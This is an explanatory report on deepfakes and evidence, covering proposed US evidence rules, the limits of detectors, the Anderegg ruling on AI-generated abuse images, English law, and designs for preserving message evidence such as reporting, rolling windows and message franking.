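Courts have some ways to stop baseless claims that evidence is fake. Furman's report cites two cases. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let the defence demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a New York federal court set aside a verdict after a lawyer told the jury, without any basis, that the other side's videos were "manufactured". In October 2026, the law blog internetcases reported an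 Iowa Supreme Court ruling that merely suggesting a video could be a deepfake does not keep it out of evidence.

Judges do not always stop lawyers from suggesting that evidence was manipulated with AI. Mitchell, on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, describes a trial in which the judge let the defence ask an agent whether a video might be AI-manipulated, even though the lawyer could offer nothing to support the theory.

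Experiments suggest that falsely calling real evidence fake works better against text than against video. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of scandals involving politicians, some followed by a false claim that the story was misinformation. These claims raised support for the politicians when the scandal was reported in text, but largely failed when there was video. The results may not apply to jurors, who hear from the other side and deliberate. The experiments also predate the newest video generators, so people may now be more willing to doubt a video.

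Maura Grossman, a lawyer and researcher who studies AI evidence, told Thomson Reuters that warning jurors too much about deepfakes could make them cynical about all evidence, even legitimate evidence. This would do the most harm to victims who have real recordings of threats.

### Two proposed rules that have stalled

Furman's committee advises on changes to the federal rules and has spent three years on AI. It has drafted two rules.

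Draft Rule 901(c) deals with suspected deepfakes. It has two steps:

1. Someone who says that AI fabricated an item must offer enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did.
2. The side offering the item must then persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

The second step is harder to satisfy than Rule 901(a). A witness's word would not usually be enough, because a good fake can fool an honest witness. In the Snapchat example, the boy could not trigger the rule just by accusing his friend. If he showed that the friend's phone had a nudify tool on it, the prosecutor would probably need Snap's records to get the screenshot admitted.

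*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the September version exempts any fake introduced to show the court that it is fake. This exception makes sense for image abuse, because without it a victim's own proof that a nude is fake could keep the nude out of evidence.

Proposed Rule 707 covers AI output that amounts to an expert opinion but is offered without an expert. For example, a detective might upload a picture to a watermark checker and report the answer without knowing how the checker works. The output would have to meet the same reliability standard as expert testimony under Rule 702, and the revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain it. Supporters, including the ACLU, told the committee that prosecutors already use AI evidence without experts. A few commentators thought there was not yet a problem to solve.

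The committee has moved slowly because it has found few cases. The Federal Judicial Center surveyed federal judges in January 2026, and 931 responded (45%). Only 15 reported a case in which someone had challenged a photo, video or recording as a deepfake. The survey did not cover state courts, and Brinsa notes that a Virginia state judge called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images.

A survey of challenges also misses fakes that nobody challenged. Brinsa describes a Texas case in which an informant gave the government fabricated recordings that led to a person's indictment. The government later dropped the charges, and the fabrication emerged in open court when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established whether AI made the recordings. The committee heard of the case only because a judge mentioned it in the survey.

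According to an opinion published by FindLaw, the 2025 California case *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* was apparently one of the first in which a trial court faced deepfake video evidence. The judge dismissed the lawsuit because the plaintiffs had submitted the fake video.

In June the committee's parent body sent proposed Rule 707 back for more study, according to Proskauer, a law firm. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already reported that the rule was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the whole project. For now, judges must use the existing rules.

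### Can a detector settle it?

A deepfake detector estimates whether AI made an image by analysing the image itself, so it can be used even if the company behind the AI tool added no watermark. Detectors often score well in laboratory tests on clean files, but a court is likely to get a compressed copy, a screenshot or a photo of a screen.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested detectors on real and fake media that had circulated online in 2024. The leading open-source image detectors had an AUC 45% lower than on earlier academic tests. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher fake score than a random real item, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Commercial detectors did better but were still less accurate than human forensic analysts. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) tested 17 detectors on images that had been shared on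 social platforms, rephotographed or rescanned, and found that current methods performed poorly on them. Both tests predate the image generators of 2026, so they probably overstate how well detectors that have not been updated would do on newer images.

Staff from OpenAI and Meta, which make the generators, also warned at the committee's October 15 meeting that courts may have no reliable way to spot fakes (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake*, 2026). Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said she did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. Anderson works on provenance records, the main alternative to detection, so she has a professional interest in them. Nobody can be sure about future methods, but her view fits the test results.

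Few courts have had to rule on a deepfake, so it is not settled whether they will accept detector output. Under Rule 702, an expert would have to show that the detector is reliable and works on images like the one in the case. A detector's error rate on clean files is a poor guide to its accuracy on a screenshot that three people have forwarded.

The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has suggested eight facts that could support a claim of fabrication. They include odd metadata, a missing original file, gaps in the record of who handled the file, and known use of AI tools by the person offering the evidence. By Brinsa's count, at most two of the eight concern what anyone can see or hear in the item. Similarly, in a fake nude case, the girl's original photo, a payment to a nudify service and the tool on the boy's phone would be better proof that AI made the image than a detector's score.

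### United States v. Anderegg

In most school cases, the girl in the picture can say it is fake. When nobody knows who the child in a picture is, a court may have to decide whether the child exists, and in some American courts the possession charge now depends on the answer.

Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the August 25, 2026 opinion of the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit. The case began in October 2023, when Meta reported to the CyberTipline that an Instagram user had sent apparently AI-made sexual images of children to a minor's account. In the message history, the user explained that he had made them with Stable Diffusion, an open image model. Police linked the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, and searched his home and devices. The government alleges that he had installed Stable Diffusion on his laptop, with added components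 for sexual content, and generated hundreds of images. It concedes that the charged images do not show a real child.

Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with transferring them to a minor under 16. A trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the appeals court agreed. It relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protects the private possession of obscene material at home, and *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), which struck down a ban on "virtual" child pornography because making it harms no real child.

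The government gave four reasons to treat AI images differently, and the court held that the Supreme Court had rejected each in 2002:

- Offenders could use the images to groom children. The Supreme Court's answer was that the government cannot ban speech because it may make a later crime more likely.
- The images could make abuse seem normal. That needed a much more direct link to abuse than the government had shown.
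- Banning them would shrink the market for real abuse images. The Supreme Court found this implausible, because convincing fakes should drive real images out of the market.
- Prosecutors can no longer easily prove that a real child is real. The government may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech.

The fourth argument is much stronger now than it was in 2002, and the judges admitted misgivings. In a separate opinion, Judges Lee and Kolar asked the Supreme Court for guidance. They also pointed to research that found hundreds of real abuse images in a major dataset for training image generators, so demand for AI images might increase demand for real ones.

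The ruling binds federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. For a picture that someone keeps at home there, the position is roughly this:

| What the picture shows | Can prosecutors charge possession alone? |
|---|---|
| A real child being abused | Yes |
| A real, identifiable child in an altered sexual image | Federal law covers it, and *Anderegg* does not decide the point |
| An invented child, in an obscene image | No, though they can still charge making or sending it |
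| An invented child, in an image that is not obscene | No, under the 2002 ruling |

A fake nude of a classmate is not protected speech just because AI generated it. The Supreme Court noted in 2002 that altered images of real children "implicate the interests of real children", but it did not rule on them.

The ruling matters most when possession is all that prosecutors can prove. A phone's logs of app use and browsing, which hold the evidence of how a picture got there, may disappear within about a month. If a new picture shows a child nobody can identify, the prosecutor has to prove that the child is real. A match with a hash that was on a list before image generators existed would be strong evidence of that. A prompt and settings stored in the image file would suggest that the image was generated, which would help the defendant against the possession charge but hurt him if prosecutors charged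 him with making the image.

### Pseudo-photographs in English law

English prosecutors do not have to prove that the child in an indecent image exists. The Protection of Children Act 1978, as amended in 1994, covers indecent "pseudo-photographs", which are images made by any method that look like photographs. If the main impression is that the person shown is a child, the law treats the picture as showing a child. Making an indecent pseudo-photograph of a child carries up to ten years in prison, and English courts count downloading as making. Possessing one carries up to five years, even at home. A separate offence covers some drawings and cartoons.

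Gullon-Scott (2026) argues in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that *Anderegg* rests on constitutional rules with no real counterpart in the UK. English law protects free expression, but no English case gives people a right to keep obscene material at home as *Stanley* does. If police in Leeds and Chicago found the same unidentified picture on two laptops, the Leeds officers could support a possession charge without establishing whether it was a photograph. They would still need to find out, because there might be a child to rescue.

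## Can evidence be kept without keeping everyone's messages?

In the courtroom example, the friend's screenshot was the only copy of the picture, and the boy could claim that the friend had swapped it. A law that made Snapchat store every picture for a year would let a court check his claim, but it would also store everyone else's pictures. Some narrower designs keep a message only when someone complains about it, while others keep just enough data to check a copy that turns up later. Companies already use some of these designs.

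### A copy for every report

The simplest design deletes everything on schedule except what a recipient reports. When a Snapchat recipient reports a picture, the app generally attaches a copy, according to Snap's *Report a Safety Concern*. If the recipient reports a text message, the app also sends some of the messages before it. Snap typically reviews a report within hours, tells the reporter what it decided, and does not tell the sender who complained.

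The copy saved from a report shows what the picture was and which account sent it, but not who made it. The company sees only part of one conversation. The design also works only if the person reporting can still open the message. Snap has a web form for other cases, but a girl who has only heard a rumour could give Snap only an account name, without the picture.

Snap advises anyone who sees something apparently illegal to contact the police immediately and then report it to Snapchat. If a picture is about to disappear, reporting it first is safer, because a report takes seconds. The call to the police should follow straight away, because Snap generally notifies people when it removes their content or acts against their account, and a sender who gets that notice can wipe their phone.

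Some apps accept reports of messages that have already disappeared. In November 2025, Instagram users could report a "vanish mode" message for up to 14 days after it disappeared, even though they could no longer see it. The user's device decrypted the message and sent it to Instagram's reviewers. The feature may not have been available in Europe or Japan.

For those two weeks, a message that both people believe is gone can still be recovered. That gives a frightened 13-year-old time to make up her mind, but it may also give a thief, an abusive partner or a government more time to find the message.

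Reporting a message creates a copy, but the company decides how long to keep it unless the law sets a period. Snap's policy sets no period for most reported content. A rule like India's, which requires platforms to keep for 180 days any content they remove after a complaint, would set one without affecting messages that nobody complained about.

### A rolling window

An ordinary report can come too late when the abuse happens live. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) began with interviews with five volunteer moderators and seven users of Discord, a chat service organised into communities. One moderator described someone streaming gory images in a voice channel and stopping before anyone could record it. Some communities use bots that copy every edited or deleted message into a channel for moderators, so moderators can still read anything a member deletes. A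 user in one such community deleted a gift link they had sent by accident, then had to ask the moderators to delete the bot's copy.

Wang and colleagues propose "ephemeral reporting" instead. The system records only a sliding window of recent conversation, such as the last 30 seconds or the last ten messages, and deletes anything older. When someone files a report, the system can confirm the authenticity of whatever is in the window. Each community chooses the window's length. To reassure users who distrust the operator, the system could encrypt the window with keys that expire.

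If the window for saving evidence has passed, moderators have to rely on witnesses. Discord logs who joined and left a voice channel, which helps moderators find people who were there. Community moderators cannot see those logs for private channels, so the reporter has to name the witnesses and may choose only friends. Wang and colleagues want moderators to get the reporter's consent before contacting anyone, and to be able to close the case if the reporter refuses. A school could also ask for the reporter's consent before interviewing other students, but it cannot drop a case of suspected child abuse because a girl is afraid of being identified.

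The window works well for live calls with a fake voice or face, which otherwise leave no recording. A mother who has just hung up on a caller using a clone of her son's voice could save the last 30 seconds. The window works less well for pictures, because a busy chat can move past them quickly. If seven students together send a message every 20 seconds, ten messages cover little more than three minutes, so a recipient who opens a picture during the day and regrets it that evening is hours too late to save it as evidence.

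The system would also briefly record everyone, including people who do nothing wrong, and some places require every participant to agree to a recording. Wang and colleagues did not build or test the system. Xbox has offered a similar feature since 2023, which lets players save a 60-second clip of voice chat to attach to a report.

### Message franking

With end-to-end encryption, the company cannot read messages, so it cannot tell whether a reported message is what the sender sent. Message franking lets the company check. Facebook's *Messenger Secret Conversations Technical Whitepaper* (2016; 2017 version) compares franking to putting a stamp on a message without learning what it says.

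The method uses HMAC-SHA256, a function that turns a key and some data into a short code. Nobody can work out the right code without the key, and any change to the data changes the code.

1. The sender's phone picks a random one-time key, N, and puts it inside the message. Together they form M. The phone then computes a commitment, T = HMAC(N, M).
2. The phone encrypts M, sends it to Facebook with T, and destroys any other copy of N.
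3. Facebook cannot read M, and T reveals nothing about it. Using a secret key of its own, K, Facebook computes a tag, R = HMAC(K, T ‖ context). The context includes the sender, the recipient and the time, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Facebook passes the encrypted message, T and R to the recipient.
4. The recipient's phone decrypts M, finds N and recomputes T. If the result doesn't match, the phone discards the message without showing it. This stops a sender from sending something that the recipient can see but cannot report.
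5. To report the message, the recipient's phone sends Facebook M, N, R and the context. Facebook recomputes T and then R. If R matches, this is the message that passed through its servers.

A photo is too large to fit in M, so M carries a key to the encrypted photo and a hash of the encrypted file. Attachments were a weak point. Namavari and Ristenpart (2025), in *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging*, write that Facebook's first design let senders evade reporting, and *SoK* (2022), a survey of such schemes, describes an attack that made reports of attachments fail. Someone sending fake nudes could have used that attack. Researchers have since published schemes with stronger proofs of security.

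Franking would defeat the boy's best reply in the courtroom example, that he sent an ordinary photo and the friend swapped it, because the friend could not produce a valid tag for a different picture without Facebook's secret key. The boy could still say that somebody else had used his account. The tag also does not show who made the picture or whether it is fake.

Wang and colleagues write that Messenger and WhatsApp both use such protocols. *Outside Looking In* (2022), a report on moderating encrypted services, notes that some encrypted services do not offer it.

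In many encrypted chats, a recipient could have forged the other person's messages, so neither can prove to an outsider what the other wrote. Cryptographers call this deniability, and it makes a private message a little more like a spoken remark. According to *SoK* (2023), a later survey of moderation under encryption, franking removes deniability against the company but not against outsiders who lack the company's key. If a whistleblower's friend turns on her, he can prove to Meta that she wrote a message, but he cannot prove it to the public. A court could then ask Meta to confirm it, so she has less protection in practice than in theory.

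The same feature means the police must rely on the company to check a tag. Facebook also changes its secret key periodically, so it can check a tag months later only if it has kept the old key.

Ordinary franking verifies each message separately, so a reporter can mislead by leaving messages out. Suppose a boy writes "send me the one of Emma", receives a fake nude and reports only the picture, so that he looks like an unwilling recipient. Namavari and Ristenpart propose that the company keep four counters for a two-person chat, recording how many messages each person has sent and received, and stamp every sending and receipt with the current counts. The boy can still choose which messages to reveal, but the counts show their order and how many are missing. A group of seven would need 14 counters. The company stores only the counters, not the conversation.

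Franking depends on the recipient's phone keeping M, N, R and the context. If the phone deletes them, nobody can verify the message. Facebook cannot recover a picture from its commitment, and a screenshot doesn't help because verification needs the exact original data, including the one-time key. In the 2017 design, phones therefore hid a disappearing message when its time ran out and deleted it shortly afterwards, so that users had a short time to report it.

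### Freezing one account sooner

Police can already make a company preserve what it holds about a named account, so the main room for improvement is in the period before they ask. A victim may take days to write a complaint, and the complaint may lack information the officer needs.

Falduti and Radu (2025), in *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation*, built a chatbot to speed up the reporting of image-based abuse. It asks victims where they are, where and when the abuse happened, when they discovered it, and what happened. It then drafts one report, in any of several languages, that the victim can send to both the platform and the police. Three legal experts tried it, including a police officer with 20 years in child protection. All three strongly agreed that it collected enough information to start a case, but the officer doubted that platforms would act on the report.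 Falduti and Radu did not test the chatbot with victims.

In its current form, the chatbot could cause evidence to be lost. Its sample report includes requests for the immediate removal of the pictures and for legal proceedings, but no request to preserve evidence. It also asks for a link to the material, which a Snap doesn't have. A better draft would give the sender's username and the dates, ask the police to send a preservation request that day, and ask the platform to keep a copy of whatever it removes. A paper form in a school office could include the same details and requests.

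A platform could also let a parent or a school request a short hold directly, without giving them access to the data. They would supply a username and dates, and the company would copy whatever it had and delete the copy after 72 hours unless the police confirmed the request. A voluntary hold might avoid the constitutional objection to US preservation requests, which depends on the government compelling the copy. Some people would misuse holds out of spite, for example by requesting one on an ex-partner's account every week, so companies would have to limit how often anyone could ask.

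### Logs without the picture

A company can delete a picture and keep a record that it was sent. The least detailed record is metadata, which most messaging companies already hold in some form. Even in Facebook's encrypted chats, delivery and read receipts were not end-to-end encrypted, so the company could in principle know when a recipient's phone displayed a message. That would help to show that a boy had opened a picture he denies seeing, but it would not show what the picture contained.

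A log of perceptual hashes would prove more, if a copy of the picture survived to compare with it. The log would be easy to store. Crisan (2023) reports in *Launching Default End-to-End Encryption on Messenger* that Messenger carries more than 1.3 billion photos and videos a day, and one 32-byte hash for each would take up about 42 gigabytes. The obstacle is that whoever held the log could search it for the senders of any picture. In an encrypted app, the log would also require client-side scanning. Franking links a copy to its sender without creating such a searchable list, but only if the original message survives.

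### Copies that people keep themselves

A recipient can save the picture without anyone's help, but other people may have reason to doubt the copy. A Discord moderator interviewed by Wang and colleagues caught a forged screenshot because its font and spacing were slightly off. Some communities now ask for a recording of someone scrolling through the chat, which is harder to fake.

However, a forger doesn't need to edit anything. Most apps show only a name and a profile picture in a chat, so someone could open an account with the boy's name and photo, send themselves a fake nude and record the conversation. Wang and colleagues suggest that a recording should also show each person's profile, including the account identifier. Anyone saving an image of an adult can do this by hand.

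Saving an image of a child is legally risky because the copy may be CSAM. US federal law gives a defence to a possession charge if someone had fewer than three such images and promptly, in good faith, either took reasonable steps to destroy them or reported them to the police and gave the police access. The defence is lost if the person lets anyone else see the images. A student who saves the picture and shows it to a counselor, as most adults would want her to, could therefore lose the defence. Prosecutors are unlikely to charge her, but a child should not have to rely on their discretion.

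The person in the picture has more protection because the REPORT Act shields her when she sends it to NCMEC in good faith. For other students, the safest course is to report the picture inside the app, write down the username and the time, and give the phone to an officer. *Outside Looking In* suggests that franking could protect a reporter by showing that she received the CSAM rather than originated it.

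### The designs side by side

| Design | Did the image exist? | Who made it? | Who sent it? | Real or fake? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy kept after a report | Yes | No | The account | Gives examiners a picture to check | A recipient has to report it |
| Rolling window | Yes, if the report is quick | No | The account | The same | Records everyone briefly |
| Message franking | Yes | No | The account, and the recipient cannot have faked the message | The same | Fails once the recipient's phone deletes the message |
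| Fast freezing, messaging company | Only if the server still has it | No | The account and its connection data | Only if the picture survives | Needs a named account |
| Fast freezing, AI tool | Yes, if the tool kept its output | The account that ordered it | No | Strong proof of a fake if the source photo survives | Someone has to identify the tool |
| Metadata log | No | No | The account that sent something | No | Shows no content |
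| Hash log | Yes, if someone has a copy to compare | No | The account | No, without a copy | Lets its holder search for senders |
| Recipient's own copy | Yes, unless someone forged it | No | The name on the screen | Gives examiners a picture to check | Legal risk if it shows a child |

Only the AI tool's records or the maker's device can show who made the image, whichever messaging design is used. Police would also need a warrant to see most of what these designs preserve.

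Reporting and fast freezing are the strongest combination because they cover different situations. Reporting works when a recipient is willing to help, even if nobody knows the suspect's real name, while freezing works when nobody will hand over the message but people know which account to look at. Franking strengthens a report in an encrypted app, but it doesn't help someone who never received the message.

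### Sixth Ward again

On the morning of August 26, adults at Sixth Ward asked students about the pictures, and no one took responsibility. If Snapchat had allowed reports for 14 days after a picture disappeared, as Instagram later did, the adults could have asked for something easier, which was for any student who had received a picture to report it on his own phone. Snap would not have told the sender. At least one of the boys who had talked to the girls may have received a picture.

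A report would have given Snap the picture, and if Snap judged it to be CSAM, federal law at the time would have required the company to report it and preserve it for a year. By the afternoon, Snap might also have sent the reporter a message confirming that the picture broke its rules. If he had shown the counselor that message, she would have had a reason to believe the girls.

The weakness is that perhaps no recipient would have reported the picture. If each of six recipients had a 10% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.9^6, or 47%. At 2% each, it would be 11%. The 10% and 2% figures are invented, and friends tend to stay silent together, which lowers the chance of a report further.

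Freezing the evidence did not require the recipients' help. A deputy with the usernames of the three accused students could have sent requests to Snapchat and TikTok that morning, whatever the principal believed. Hollingsworth and Brook write that more girls reported during the day that they were victims. The pictures were also still spreading, so the deputy should have sent a second round of requests at the end of the school day to cover anything sent after the first.

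Neither design would have let the principal see a picture by 2 o'clock, because Snap would not have shown her a reported image and the police would still have needed a warrant for a frozen account. The pictures were on the boy's phone, and he took it onto the bus. Holding the phone while an officer applied for a warrant might have spared the girl that bus ride, if the officer had enough grounds. The designs would mainly have helped detectives later, if he had wiped the phone at home.

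### What privacy advocates and police object to

Privacy advocates can object that a report exposes more than the abuse. Reporting an encrypted chat also sends recent messages to the company, according to Meta's *Report a message or conversation on Messenger*. Wang and colleagues put the number at 30 for Messenger and 50 for Google Chat. Those messages may include a friend's medical news, which the friend has not agreed to share. Letting users choose which messages to send with a report would reduce this harm, and counters like those Namavari and Ristenpart propose would show reviewers where messages were missing.

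A broader worry is that a system for checking reported messages could grow into one that checks all of them. *Outside Looking In* answers that user reporting does not break the promise of encryption, because one of the people in the conversation chooses to reveal the message. It adds that newer variants could break that promise, so companies should publish exactly what their version guarantees. Whether a participant chose to reveal the message seems the right place to draw the line. A retention window on the recipient's own phone is acceptable by that standard if nothing leaves the phone without a report, but a server that stores readable copies of everyone's messages is not, even if it keeps them for only two weeks.

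Police can object that people often stay silent, which is the best argument against relying on reports alone. Wang and colleagues cite a survey finding that 47% of people who had experienced online harassment did not report their harasser. In a deepfake case, the recipients may be the offender's friends, who have even less reason to report him. But most retention laws would not let police recover the image either, because they cover only metadata.

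They can also say that two weeks is too short, because families sometimes learn of the images months later. A longer window would help those families but expose everyone else for longer. After the window closes, the maker's phone, the AI tool's records and payment records may still hold evidence, and police can pursue those without any change to how messages disappear.

The hardest case for these designs is an anonymous sender whom no recipient reports. Freezing an account's data requires at least a username, and the account may lead only to an IP address whose owner the internet provider can no longer identify. Keeping everyone's IP addresses for a short time would help in such cases, and reports and freezes cannot replace it.
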